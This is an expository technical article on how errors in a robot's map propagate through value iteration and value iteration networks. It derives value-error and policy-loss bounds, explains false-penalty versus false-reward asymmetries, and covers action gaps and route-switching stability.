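# How small map errors affect neural networks that plan by value iteration

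## Value iteration and the networks that contain it

Value iteration is a planning algorithm that goes back to Richard Bellman's work in the 1950s. It gives every position on a map a number, called its value, and repeatedly updates each value from the values around it until the best move from any position is to the neighboring position with the highest value. In *Value Iteration Networks*, Tamar, Wu and colleagues (2016) at UC Berkeley built a neural network with a fixed number of value-iteration steps among its layers and trained it to navigate new maps. Such a network is called a value iteration network, or VIN.

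A network of this kind plans on the map it receives, and maps can contain mistakes. A range sensor can miss a glass door, or register an obstacle where there is only a shadow. Each cell's value depends on its neighbours' values, which depend on those of their own neighbours, so one wrong cell could in principle affect values across the whole map. The arithmetic of the update determines whether the error spreads that far and whether it changes how the robot moves.

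### A robot on a grid

As an example, a robot moves across a floor divided into square cells. Each cell the robot can occupy is a state, written $s$. In each state it can take an action $a$, which here is a step to one of the eight surrounding cells. The transition rule $P(s'\mid s,a)$ gives the probability that the robot ends up in cell $s'$ after taking action $a$ in cell $s$. If the robot's wheels never slip, this probability is 1 for the intended cell and 0 for every other. If they sometimes slip, it might be 0.9 for the intended cell and 0.1 for staying put. The reward $R(s,a)$ is the score for each step. In one experiment, Tamar and colleagues gave +1 for reaching the goal, −1 for falling into a hole and −0.01 for any other step, to favour short routes.

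The last part of the model is the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives $t$ steps from now is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, so later rewards count for less. States, actions, transitions, rewards and the discount factor together make up a Markov decision process, the standard model of step-by-step decisions. The value of a cell is the total discounted reward that the robot can expect if it starts there and acts as well as possible.

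Value iteration computes these values by starting from a guess, usually zero everywhere, and applying one update over and over:

$$Q_n(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_n(s'), \qquad V_{n+1}(s) = \max_a Q_n(s,a)$$

$Q_n(s,a)$ is the score of action $a$ in cell $s$, the immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever the action leads. The cell's new value is the score of its best action.

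For example, take a corridor with the rewards above, where $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the run ends at the goal. After one update, the cell next to the goal has the value 1, and every other cell has −0.01. After two updates, the cell two steps away has −0.01 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.89. After three, the next one along has −0.01 + 0.9 × 0.89 = 0.791. The goal's effect spreads one cell per update. Once it has reached every cell, the values increase towards the goal, so the robot can get there by always moving to the neighbouring cell with the highest value. With enough updates, the values converge to the optimal ones.

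Value iteration run to convergence with the correct movement rules is an exact planner, and so is a shortest-path search such as Dijkstra's algorithm. Exact here means that the planner finds the best route on the map it is given. If the map is wrong, that route may not be the best one in the real environment.

### From image to move

Value iteration requires the transitions and rewards to be supplied in advance. *Towards real-world navigation with deep differentiable planners* (2021) describes this as the limitation that the VIN removes, since the network learns both from data. Ordinary neural-network training can do this because every operation in the update is differentiable, or close enough that one can calculate how a small change in a weight changes the output.

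In the grid experiments of Tamar and colleagues, the network received the robot's position and a two-layer image, with one layer containing a 1 at every obstacle and 0 elsewhere, and the other containing a 1 at the goal. A small convolutional network then turned the image into a reward map, a grid with one reward or penalty per cell. (A convolution slides a small window of weights over a grid and computes a weighted sum of the values under the window at each cell.) The network learned the rewards without being given target values for them. When Tamar and colleagues plotted the rewards after training, they were strongly negative at obstacles, strongly positive at the goal and slightly negative everywhere else, much as a person would have set them.

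Planning starts from the reward map. The network keeps a separate copy of the grid, a channel, for each action, and each channel has its own small filters. *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024) writes the step in a form close to this:

$$Q_a(s) = \sum_{\delta}\big(W^R_{a,\delta}\,R(s+\delta) + W^V_{a,\delta}\,V(s+\delta)\big), \qquad V(s) \leftarrow \max_a Q_a(s)$$

Here $\delta$ runs over the cell itself and its eight neighbours, $W^R$ weights the rewards there, and $W^V$ weights the current values. The filters take the place of the discounted transition probabilities. For a step to the north-west, the textbook value filter has $\gamma$ in its top-left corner and zeros elsewhere, so the convolution takes the north-western neighbour's value and multiplies it by the discount factor. The new value of each cell is then the maximum across the channels at that cell.

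A trained network may not learn the textbook filter. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scaling Value Iteration Networks to 5000 Layers for Extreme Long-Term Planning* that the learned weights do not have to be probabilities or add up to one. The channels do not have to match compass directions either. For example, Tamar and colleagues used ten channels for a robot with eight moves. This freedom matters for map errors because the weights determine how strongly an error in one cell's value affects the values of neighboring cells.

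The network feeds the new values back in with the unchanged reward map and repeats the step $K$ times. $K$ is fixed by design, however hard the map is. Tamar and colleagues set it to 10 for 8×8 maps, 20 for 16×16 and 36 for 28×28. A goal $L$ steps away needs at least $L$ updates to influence the robot's cell, so the network could not plan a winding route of more than 36 moves on the largest maps. All $K$ repetitions use the same weights. When the researchers gave each repetition its own weights, success on 16×16 maps fell from 99.3% to 95.6%, and with a fifth of the training data it fell from 98.2% to 91.9%.

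After the last repetition, the network reads out only the ten channel scores at the robot's own cell, and a final layer turns them into a probability for each of the eight moves. The robot steps, and the network reads out the scores at its new cell. An error anywhere on the map can therefore change the robot's next move only by changing those ten scores.

The VIN also differs from the exact planner in using the same filters in every cell, a property that *Value Propagation Networks* (2018) calls translation invariance. An obstacle makes a particular move impossible in a particular place, but the VIN's movement rule cannot represent this because it is the same everywhere. The VIN can only discourage the move by giving the obstacle a low reward in the reward map, and this reliance on the reward map is a weakness.

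### Training on shortest paths

Tamar and colleagues trained their main grid networks by imitation. They generated 5,000 random maps, drew seven pairs of start and goal on each, and used an exact planner to compute the shortest path for every pair, which gave 35,000 paths. Each cell along a path became a training example, with the planner's move as the correct answer. Training penalised low probabilities for that move and traced the penalty back through all $K$ updates to the filters and the reward map.

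The training loss therefore depended only on the network's moves. It had no term requiring the values inside the network to be correct or to respond sensibly when a map cell changed. Two networks could choose the same move in every training example and still have different filters, so a wrong cell might affect one much more than the other.

The results made the VIN well known. Tamar and colleagues tested the VIN on new maps and counted a run as a success if the robot reached the goal without hitting an obstacle. They compared it with a plain convolutional network and with a fully convolutional network whose first filter spanned the whole image.

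| Map size | $K$ | VIN | Plain convolutional | Fully convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8×8 | 10 | 99.6% | 97.9% | 97.3% |
| 16×16 | 20 | 99.3% | 87.6% | 88.3% |
| 28×28 | 36 | 97% | 74.2% | 76.6% |

On the largest maps, the VIN reached the goal far more often than the fully convolutional network, even though it disagreed with the exact planner's move slightly more often (11% of the time versus 9%). Tamar and colleagues concluded that the VIN makes its mistakes on less important parts of the route. Some of these moves may not be mistakes, because several moves are often equally good on open floor and the training label gives only one. The number of wrong moves is a poor guide to whether a run reaches the goal, and the same caution applies to counting moves that change after a map error.

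A robot can also reach the goal by a needlessly long route. A network's excess cost is how much worse its route is than the exact planner's route on the same map. Tamar and colleagues measured a version of this, the extra length of the successful routes, and found it small at every map size.

None of these figures measures robustness. The test maps were new to the network, but they were correct, and they came from the same random generator as the training maps. What the 97% establishes is that the network generalises from one clean map to another; nobody had altered a cell to see what happened. (An experiment on overhead images of Mars comes a little closer, because there the network had to infer the obstacles for itself.)

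The figures are also dated. In 2024, Wang, Wu and colleagues tested the original design on 35×35 mazes. It succeeded on 68.4% of tasks with shortest paths of up to 100 steps and on none with longer ones. Their successor, which computes a separate movement rule for each cell and runs 600 updates on mazes of that size, stayed above 99% for paths of up to 300 steps. The 68.4% is not directly comparable with the earlier 97%, because mazes with four possible moves are harder than scattered obstacles with eight. Like the earlier test maps, these mazes contained no errors.

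### False readings and real changes

A robustness test can introduce either a false reading, where the map given to the planner differs from the world, or a real change, where the world itself is different and the map shows it correctly. An example of a real change is a crate that someone has left in a doorway.

Research on reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and error, makes a similar distinction. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, study agents whose observations are wrong while the true state is unchanged. For example, a car with a GPS error plans from the wrong location and may hit a wall, although the error has moved neither the car nor the wall. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) gives the simpler example of an Atari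 game, where changing pixels on the screen does not move anything in the game. Zhang and colleagues contrast this with older work in which the agent observes the true state but the environment's transitions change. A crate in a doorway is a change of this second kind, because a step into that cell no longer succeeds.

Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, note that a wrong observation affects later events only if it changes the agent's decision, whereas a change in the environment's dynamics affects them directly. A phantom obstacle in a corner that the robot never visits may therefore change hundreds of values without doing any harm.

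A good planner should respond to a real change and not be misled by a false reading. Suppose the map has a 1, meaning blocked, in the only doorway on the short route. If a crate stands there, the detour is right, and a network that still heads for the doorway has failed. If the doorway is open and the sensor is at fault, the detour wastes time. The input grid is the same in both cases, so no planner working from that one map can get both right, and an exact planner would take the detour every time. Telling the cases apart requires more information, such as a second sensor or yesterday's map.

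A changed route therefore doesn't prove that the network is at fault. The fair test is to compare the network with an exact planner on the same altered map. If both take the detour, the sensor is at fault. If the exact planner keeps its route but the network abandons it or drives into the wall, the fault is in the network.

The term "adversarial example" can obscure whether a change to the map also changes the right answer. In image recognition, it means a slight alteration that changes the classifier's answer but not the right one. In path planning, *A Training-based Identification Approach to VIN Adversarial Examples* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2018) uses the term for maps with added obstacles, which can change the right answer.

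There is a second distinction, between random and adversarial perturbations, and it concerns how someone picks the alteration. A random perturbation comes from some model of noise: each cell might flip with a probability of 1%. An adversarial perturbation is the worst one available within a budget. In the notation of Schott and colleagues, the attacker looks for the altered input $x'$ that moves the output of the network $f$ furthest,

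$$\max_{x'} \; \mathcal{L}\big(f(x), f(x')\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x - x' \rVert \le \epsilon$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between two outputs and $\epsilon$ is the budget. On a grid the budget could be a single cell. A 28×28 map has 784 cells, and if only one of them would send the robot astray, a random flip finds it once in 784 tries on average, while an attacker who can test them all finds it every time. The same network would look almost perfect in the random test and hopeless in the adversarial one. Both results would be correct, one about a noisy sensor and the other about a saboteur or very bad luck. Either kind of perturbation can be a false reading or a real change: an attacker may spoof the sensor, or may simply carry a crate into the doorway.

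Confusing false readings with real changes can do damage in training as well as in testing. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, showed this for classifiers of handwritten digits. They took a classifier with a mathematical guarantee that 87% of its test images would keep the correct original label under any pixel changes up to a certain size. Then they made changes within that size that, to human judges, turned one digit into another. The classifier agreed with the humans on 60% of these images when a program had made the changes, and on 12% when people had made them by hand, because it had learned to ignore small changes even when they altered the digit. The problem carries over readily to planners, because the size of a change to a map is a poor guide to its importance. If a single changed cell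 closes the only door, a planner trained to keep its course whenever one cell changes would drive straight at it.

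## How an error in the map spreads through exact value iteration

In 2017 Liu and colleagues tried to obstruct a VIN by adding obstacles to its map. They argued that this should work because a VIN performs value iteration over the whole environment, so errors in its observations unavoidably accumulate during planning. They did not derive this claim.

Exact value iteration is a good first test of the argument. Its update rule is explicit, so one can calculate how much error each update adds, and any accumulation that comes from planning as such must appear there too. (A trained network may do worse, because its learned updates can enlarge errors that the exact update would shrink.)

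Errors could accumulate during value iteration in two ways, which have very different worst cases. The map may be wrong but stay the same throughout planning, so that every update uses the same wrong reward. This is the case for a VIN that receives one faulty map. Alternatively, each update may add a new error, for example because a program re-estimates the values from noisy data every time.

### How large the value error can become

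Suppose the planner uses a reward $\tilde R(s,a)$ that differs from the correct $R(s,a)$ by at most $\varepsilon$ for every step, while the transition rule, the discount factor and the starting values are correct. Let $e_n$ be the largest difference in any cell between the values from the wrong map and the values from the correct map after $n$ updates. Then $e_0 = 0$.

In the score of each move, the wrong map shifts the reward by at most $\varepsilon$ and the discounted value of the next cell by at most $\gamma e_n$. The update then takes the highest score, and if no score has shifted by more than a certain amount, the highest score cannot have shifted by more than that amount either. Therefore

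$$e_{n+1} \le \varepsilon + \gamma\, e_n, \qquad\text{so}\qquad e_K \le \varepsilon\,(1+\gamma+\dots+\gamma^{K-1}) = \varepsilon\,\frac{1-\gamma^K}{1-\gamma}.$$

For a reward error of 0.01 per step, the bound comes to the following:

| Updates $K$ | $\gamma = 0.9$ | $\gamma = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.065 | 0.096 |
| 20 | 0.088 | 0.182 |
| 36 | 0.098 | 0.304 |
| 600 | 0.100 | 0.998 |

So the error accumulates but never exceeds $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The correct values can grow by the same factor. If no reward is larger than 1, no value after $K$ updates is larger than $(1-\gamma^K)/(1-\gamma)$, and a reward error of 1% produces a value error of at most 1% of that maximum for any $K$.

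The number of cells does not appear in the formula, so planning over the whole environment does not in itself make the error grow. Size still matters indirectly, because a larger environment needs more updates and, if distant goals are to count, a discount factor closer to 1, and both raise the bound.

The bound is exact if the map overstates every reward by $\varepsilon$ and the run never ends. Every value is then too high by $\varepsilon(1-\gamma^K)/(1-\gamma)$. Every move's score is too high by the same amount, so the robot moves just as it would with the correct map. The largest possible error in the values can therefore be harmless. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* identifies which changes to the rewards are always safe. One can multiply all rewards by a positive constant, or add to each step the difference in some potential between the cells at its two ends. (Ignoring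 discounting, the added differences cancel along a route, so the totals for all routes between the same two cells change by the same amount.) Without more knowledge of the environment, any other change, such as a phantom obstacle in a single cell, may alter the best route.

Wrong starting values behave quite differently from a wrong map. Run value iteration twice on the same map from different starting values, and each update multiplies the largest difference between the two runs by at most $\gamma$. Scherrer and Lesner (2012), in *On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Stationary Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, give a bound that puts both effects side by side. If $V_0$ is the starting guess, $V^*$ the correct final values and $\varepsilon$ the most that any update can be off, then

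$$\max_s |V^*(s)-V_K(s)| \;\le\; \gamma^K \max_s|V^*(s)-V_0(s)| \;+\; \frac{1-\gamma^K}{1-\gamma}\,\varepsilon .$$

The first term shrinks with more updates. With $\gamma = 0.99$, about 70% of a starting error can remain after 36 updates, but only 0.2% can remain after 600. The second term grows toward its upper limit. A wrong map contributes to the second term because the planner adds the reward map again in every update, so more updates cannot remove the map's error as they do the error in the initial guess.

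### One wrong cell

The uniform bound allows every cell to be wrong at once, but a sensor fault is often confined to one cell. The error then spreads at most one cell per update, as the goal's effect does, so after $K$ updates every cell more than $K$ steps away still has the value it would have with the correct map.

In the corridor from the earlier example, $\gamma = 0.9$, reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, and every other step carries a penalty of 0.01. If the map falsely shows a penalty of 0.5 for stepping into the cell two steps from the goal, the value of the cell three steps from the goal converges to 0.291 instead of 0.791, an error of 0.5. The error spreads backwards along routes that lead through the faulty cell, and each further step multiplies it by 0.9, so it is 0.45 one cell further back and 0.405 in the next. The two cells nearest the goal have no error, because a robot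 that starts there never steps into the faulty cell.

On a general map, and with wheels that may slip, the effect of one cell depends on how often the robot visits it. Fix a policy $\pi$, which is a rule that gives a move for every cell. If the reward for stepping into cell $c$ is wrong by $\delta$, the value of starting at $s$ and following $\pi$ is wrong by $\delta$ times

$$I_\pi(s,c) = \sum_{t\ge 1} \gamma^{t-1}\,\Pr(\text{the robot is in } c \text{ after } t \text{ steps}).$$

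Munos and Moore (1999) introduced a measure of this kind in *Influence and Variance of a Markov Chain*. They called the extent to which a change at one state affects the values at others its influence, and used it to decide where a planner with a coarse grid should split its cells into smaller ones.

Influence also explains why the bound does not depend on map size. The robot is in exactly one cell after each step, so the probabilities in $I_\pi(s,c)$ sum to 1 over all cells $c$ for every $t$, and the total influence is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$. With 36 updates and $\gamma = 0.99$, the total is 30.4, divided among the 784 cells of a 28×28 map. A larger map divides the same total among more cells. Most cells have almost no influence, while a doorway on the only route has an influence close to 1 for each time the robot passes through it.

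Discounting with distance only partly protects the robot from map errors. Stronger discounting shrinks distant errors, but an error close to the robot keeps its full size, and the differences in score that guide the robot shrink too. Ten steps away, an error has 90% of its original size at $\gamma = 0.99$ and 35% at $\gamma = 0.9$, and the effect of the goal shrinks at the same rate. Suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, other steps give none, and the robot stands 36 steps away on open floor. The best move and a sideways step then differ in score by $\gamma^{35}(1-\gamma)$, which is 0.007 at $\gamma = 0.99$ and 0.0025 at $\gamma = 0.9$.

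### From wrong values to a worse route

The user cares about the policy loss, which is how much less reward the robot collects in the real environment by following the planner's moves instead of the best ones. A standard result bounds this loss in terms of the error in the planner's values. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, credit the result to a 1987 textbook by Dimitri Bertsekas and tighten it by a factor of $\gamma$. Their bound assumes that the planner's values are within $\eta$ of the correct ones in every cell, and that the planner picks the highest-scoring move in each cell using the correct rewards and transitions for that one step. The policy loss is then at most $2\gamma\eta/(1-\gamma)$ from any starting cell.

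To prove the bound, let $z$ be the cell where the loss, $L(z)$, is greatest, $a$ the best move there and $b$ the move that the planner picks. With the planner's values, $b$ scores at least as high as $a$. The next cell's value may be too high by up to $\eta$ after $b$ and too low by up to $\eta$ after $a$, so the true score of $b$ is at most $2\gamma\eta$ below that of $a$. The loss from the next cell onward is at most $L(z)$ and is multiplied by $\gamma$. Hence $L(z) \le 2\gamma\eta + \gamma L(z)$, and solving for $L(z)$ gives the bound. The proof assumes a finite number of states and actions, a run without a time limit and a discount factor below 1. The course notes *Upper bounds on policy loss* contain a similar short proof for planners whose errors are in the action scores themselves.

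For a planner that makes a fresh error of up to $\varepsilon$ in every update, the value error can reach $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. Putting this in place of $\eta$ gives a policy loss of at most

$$\frac{2\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the bound is 198. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best possible total is 100, so the bound rules out nothing.

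A wrong map that stays fixed has a much better guarantee, although the value error can be just as large. The reason is that the planner's policy is the best one for some consistent map, only not for the real one. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, set out the argument. Write $V^\pi$ for the real value of a policy and $\tilde V^\pi$ for its value on the wrong map, and let $\pi^*$ be the best policy in reality and $\tilde\pi$ the best on the wrong map. Then

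$$V^{\pi^*}-V^{\tilde\pi} = \big(V^{\pi^*}-\tilde V^{\pi^*}\big) + \big(\tilde V^{\pi^*}-\tilde V^{\tilde\pi}\big) + \big(\tilde V^{\tilde\pi}-V^{\tilde\pi}\big).$$

The middle bracket is zero or negative because $\tilde\pi$ is the best policy on the wrong map. Each of the other two brackets compares one policy on two maps. Rewards that differ by at most $\varepsilon$ per step can change that policy's value by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The policy loss is therefore at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which is 2 with the same numbers. The proof assumes that value iteration has converged and that the transitions are correct.

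Both bounds are tight, but the situations that reach them are not equally plausible. For the fixed map, a realistic example is a robot that must choose between two loops and then drive round the chosen one forever. One loop gives a reward of 0.50 per step and the other 0.52. A map with errors of 0.01 can show 0.51 for both, and if the robot breaks the tie the wrong way, it loses 0.02 per step, or 2 in total.

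The example in which the loss approaches 198 is more complicated. Scherrer and Lesner, who argued in 2012 that the bound is tight for value iteration, borrowed the environment from an earlier proof about a related algorithm. It is a row of numbered states. In each state the robot can move one place down the row without penalty, which is always the right choice, or stay where it is and receive a penalty that is larger further up the row. At update $k$, the error lowers the value of state $k$ by $\varepsilon$ and raises that of state $k+1$ by $\varepsilon$, so the error moves one place up the row with each update. The values spread up the row at the same speed, so each new error lands where the earlier ones have just arrived. In one state, the accumulated errors make staying look as good as moving. If the planner breaks this tie the wrong way, the robot stays there for ever and receives the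 penalty at every step. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the loss is 60 after 36 updates and approaches 198 as the updates continue. *Tight Performance Bounds for Approximate Modified Policy Iteration with Non-Stationary Policies* (2013) uses a similar moving error to establish matching lower bounds for a wider family of algorithms.

The 2017 claim seems to describe this kind of accumulation, which requires an error that changes with every update in step with the spreading values. A single faulty map cannot produce such an error. Scherrer and Lesner show that even when each update adds a new error, much of the damage comes from how the planner uses its results. A planner normally takes all its moves from the last set of values. If it instead takes the first move from the last set, the second from the set before that, and so on back to the start before repeating the cycle, the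 limit of the bound falls from 198 to 1.98. Recent errors also weigh more than old ones. In Farahmand's analysis in *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning*, an error's weight shrinks by a factor of $\gamma$ with each later update, so at $\gamma = 0.99$ an error in the first of 36 updates has about 70% of the weight of one in the last.

Under all of these bounds, a small policy loss does not guarantee that the robot reaches its goal. Singh and Yee point out that under strong discounting, a policy that never reaches the goal may be worth nearly as much as one that does. At $\gamma = 0.9$, for instance, a goal worth 1 that lies 50 steps away adds less than 0.006 to the value of the robot's current state, so a policy can have a guaranteed loss below 0.01 and still never reach the goal.

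A planner also cannot detect a wrong map by checking its own values. Singh and Yee cite a 1971 result by Porteus that if one further update changes no value by more than $\delta$, the values are within $\delta/(1-\gamma)$ of the optimal values for the map in use. A planner that has fully converged on a wrong map therefore passes this check with $\delta = 0$.

### When the movement rules are wrong

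A planner may also have the wrong transition probabilities. The classic bound for this case is the simulation lemma, which *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) traces to work by Kearns and Singh in 2002. Let $\varepsilon_R$ be the largest reward error and $\varepsilon_T$ the largest transition error, where the transition error is the sum of the absolute differences between the assumed and the real probabilities. If the planner assumes that a step succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves the robot in place, while the real probability is 0.895, then $\varepsilon_T$ is 0.01. With rewards between 0 and 1, the value of any fixed policy is wrong by at most

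$$\frac{\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward error of 0.01 contributes 1 to this bound, and a transition error of 0.01 contributes 49.5. The transition error contributes more because it can put the robot in the wrong place for every step that follows, whereas a wrong reward affects only one step.

Lobel and Parr show that the lemma overstates the danger. Its usual proof lets the model misplace a further share of the probability at every step, even after it has misplaced all of it. They track instead how much the real and the predicted distributions of the robot's position still overlap. At least a fraction $1-\varepsilon_T/2$ of the overlap survives each step, so after $t$ steps at least $(1-\varepsilon_T/2)^t$ remains. Only the part outside the overlap can earn entirely different rewards. Summing over all steps gives

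$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon_T/2)},$$

which comes to 33 instead of 49.5 for the transition error above. The policy loss is at most twice that, or 66 out of a possible 100. Lobel and Parr prove that their value bound cannot be improved, by means of two states. The robot really stays for ever in a state that pays 1 per step, while the faulty model has it leaking, with probability $\varepsilon_T/2$ per step, into a state that pays nothing.

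These formulas are of little use for an ordinary map fault, because a single wrong wall is a large error. If the planner's map shows an opening where there is a wall, the robot moves through with certainty in the model but stays put with certainty in reality, so $\varepsilon_T$ takes its maximum value of 2 and the tight bound is 99 out of 100. Treating the wall as a penalty, as a VIN does, doesn't help, because one cell's reward is then wrong by about 1 and $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ is about 200. The bounds are so large because they allow for such an error in every cell. The effect of a single misplaced wall depends on where it is and which routes avoid it.

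### False penalties and false rewards

The maximum in the update treats errors in opposite directions differently. Suppose the reward for stepping into one cell $c$ is wrong by $\delta$, which is negative for a false penalty and positive for a false reward. Let $\pi^*$ again be the best policy on the correct map and $\tilde\pi$ the best on the wrong one. Once the values have converged, the value error at any cell $s$ satisfies

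$$\delta\, I_{\pi^*}(s,c) \;\le\; \tilde V(s)-V(s) \;\le\; \delta\, I_{\tilde\pi}(s,c).$$

The left-hand inequality holds because the old policy can still be followed on the wrong map, so the optimal value there is at least as high as the old policy's. The right-hand inequality holds because the new policy can also be followed on the correct map, where it can do no better than the optimal policy.

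A false penalty lowers the value by at most $|\delta|$ times the cell's influence under the old policy. If the old route never touched the cell, the error is zero. If it did, the planner can switch to another route, and the value falls by no more than the return lost by taking the detour. A phantom obstacle in the middle of an open floor may therefore have no effect, since there are often several equally short routes around it. In a corridor with no alternative route, the full penalty applies.

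With a false reward, the planner's new policy determines how large the error can be, and the planner chooses that policy to collect the reward. Take a false reward of 0.1 at $\gamma = 0.99$. A robot that steps in and out of the cell appears to collect it on every second step, which is worth

$$0.1\,(1+\gamma^2+\gamma^4+\dots) = \frac{0.1}{1-0.99^2} \approx 5.$$

A cost of 0.01 per step subtracts 1 in total and leaves about 4, four times the reward for reaching the goal. The best policy on this map is therefore to shuttle back and forth and never reach the goal. A false penalty of 0.1 in the same cell would make the robot step around the cell or, at worst, lose 0.1 passing through it. The effect of the false reward depends heavily on the discount factor. At $\gamma = 0.9$, it is worth only about 0.5 before step costs, and a robot near the goal would still go there.

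A missed obstacle acts like a false reward because it removes a penalty that should be there. If the resulting gap offers a shortcut, every route through it will look better than it is. A planner that searches the whole map for the best route will find such gaps wherever they help.

The same asymmetry makes noisy maps look too good on average, even if the sensor is equally likely to err in either direction. Suppose two routes both cost 10, and the map independently shows each as 9 or 11 with equal probability. The planner picks the route with the lower cost on the map. At least one route shows 9 in three cases out of four, and both show 11 in the fourth, so the chosen route's expected cost on the map is 9.5, while its actual cost is 10.

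The argument extends to any map. For a fixed policy, the value is a weighted sum of the rewards, so zero-mean noise in the rewards leaves the average value unchanged. But value iteration takes the maximum value over all policies, and the average of this maximum is at least as high as the average value of any single policy. The planned value is therefore too high on average, unless one policy is best on every noisy version of the map.

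Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated the size of this bias for a single update. If $n$ moves are equally good, and independent noise spread evenly between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ disturbs the value of each, the maximum is too high by

$$\varepsilon\,\frac{n-1}{n+1}$$

on average, before discounting. For two moves this is a third of $\varepsilon$, and for the eight moves of a grid robot it is 78%. The bias vanishes if the best move is so far ahead that noise cannot change the order. Thrun and Schwartz expected it to be close to its maximum in finely divided navigation tasks, where many moves lead to places of nearly equal value.

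Their noise came from a learning program that re-estimated its values as it went along, so the biases could build up over many updates. They tested this with a simulated robot that had five moves, a reward of 1 for the goal and a penalty of 1 for collisions. Learning failed completely when $\gamma$ was 0.98 or higher, and some of the neural networks they tried produced values more than 10 above their targets, although no run could earn more than 1. These figures do not carry over to a planner with one fixed noisy map, whose value error stays below $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The direction of the bias does. (Double estimators, which choose a move with one set of values and score it with another, are a common remedy.)

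### When the route changes

Whether a value error changes the route depends mainly on how large it is relative to the differences in value between moves. The action gap in a cell is the difference in value between the best move and the second-best. If every move's value is wrong by less than half the gap, the planner still chooses the best move, because that move's value can fall by at most half the gap and the second-best's can rise by at most half. Farahmand notes that below this threshold, the exact size of the error doesn't affect the choice. If the gap is very small, the planner may well choose the wrong move, but the loss in value is then small.

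Farahmand used this to explain why robots often behave almost perfectly with values that are still far from correct. In a chain of 500 states with $\gamma = 0.95$, the value error shrank roughly like $\gamma^k$ over $k$ updates and the policy loss roughly like $\gamma^{1.85k}$. After 50 updates, the first factor is about 0.08 and the second about 0.009. He proves that the loss shrinks faster than the value error if the robot visits few states with a small but non-zero gap. The theorem covers only tasks with two actions, and a grid with many nearly equal routes may not meet its condition. *Increasing the Action Gap* (2015) modifies the updates to widen the gap while still leading to an optimal policy, so that errors in the values do less harm to the choice of moves.

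The half-gap rule is cautious because it assumes that errors make the best action look worse and the alternative look better. Suppose a robot can reach its goal by two routes that share no cells, one 10 cells long and the other 12. Each cell costs 1 and there is no discounting, so the action gap at the start is 2. If the map adds 0.3 to the cost of every cell on the shorter route only, that route appears to cost 13, and the planner takes the longer one. If the map adds 0.3 to every cell on both routes, they appear to cost 13 and 15.6. The gap grows to 2.6 and the planner still takes the shorter route, although the total error is more than twice as large.

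The planner changes its route when the total error on the shorter route exceeds the total error on the longer one by more than the gap. With errors of up to $\varepsilon$ per cell, the worst case raises the cost of all 10 cells on the shorter route and lowers the cost of all 12 on the longer one. This shifts the difference between the routes by $22\varepsilon$, so the choice cannot change if $\varepsilon$ is below 0.09. Random errors are much less likely to change the route because they partly cancel. If each cell's cost is independently 0.3 too high or 0.3 too low with equal probability, the choice flips on only about 7% of maps. A sensor with a consistent fault on one side of a building is therefore worse than a noisy one with errors of the same size.

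The example also shows how excess cost, which measures how well a network plans with the map it receives, differs from policy loss, which also includes the harm done by sensor errors. When the false reading diverts the exact planner to the longer route, the robot's actual cost is 12 instead of 10, a policy loss of 2. The planner's excess cost is zero, because excess cost compares a route with the exact planner's route on the same map, and 12 is the lowest cost available on that map. A network that received the same faulty map and kept to the shorter route would have an excess cost of 1 (13 against 12), even though the robot's actual cost would be 2 lower.

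An exact planner can change its whole route after a tiny change to the map. Kumabe and Yoshida (2022), in *Lipschitz Continuous Algorithms for Graph Problems*, give the example of two separate paths of almost equal length. If the shorter one becomes slightly longer than the other, Dijkstra's algorithm switches paths, and every step of the route changes. An algorithm is Lipschitz continuous if its output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its input. They prove that no deterministic shortest-path algorithm can be Lipschitz continuous if it guarantees a route within some fixed factor of the shortest. As the lengths shift gradually from favouring one path to favouring the other, the output must jump at some point.

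The length of the shortest path can change by no more than the total change in the lengths of the connections. If two routes have lengths 10 and 10.01 and the first grows by 0.02, the robot takes an entirely different route but travels only 0.01 farther than before. Counting the moves that changed would make this small increase look like a large failure.

Kumabe and Yoshida also show that an algorithm can be more stable if it uses randomness and allows slightly longer routes. For any tolerance $\tau$ between 0 and 1, they construct a randomised algorithm whose routes are at most $1+\tau$ times the shortest length, and whose expected change is at most about $(\log n)^3/\tau$ times the change in the input, where $n$ is the number of places on the map. This stability guarantee weakens as $\tau$ shrinks, and they prove that some trade-off between route length and stability is unavoidable.

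That guarantee covers only changes in length. Kumabe and Yoshida exclude changes that remove a connection, because these can force any reasonable algorithm to switch routes. For example, closing a doorway on the 10-cell route makes even an exact planner switch to the 12-cell route, so a changed route alone does not show a defect.

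## Why learned planners can send values through walls

When a doorway closes, an exact planner deletes the connection, and no route can use it. A standard VIN applies the same movement rule to every cell, so it can only add a penalty to the wall cell. The goal's value can therefore still pass through the wall cell, reduced by the penalty.

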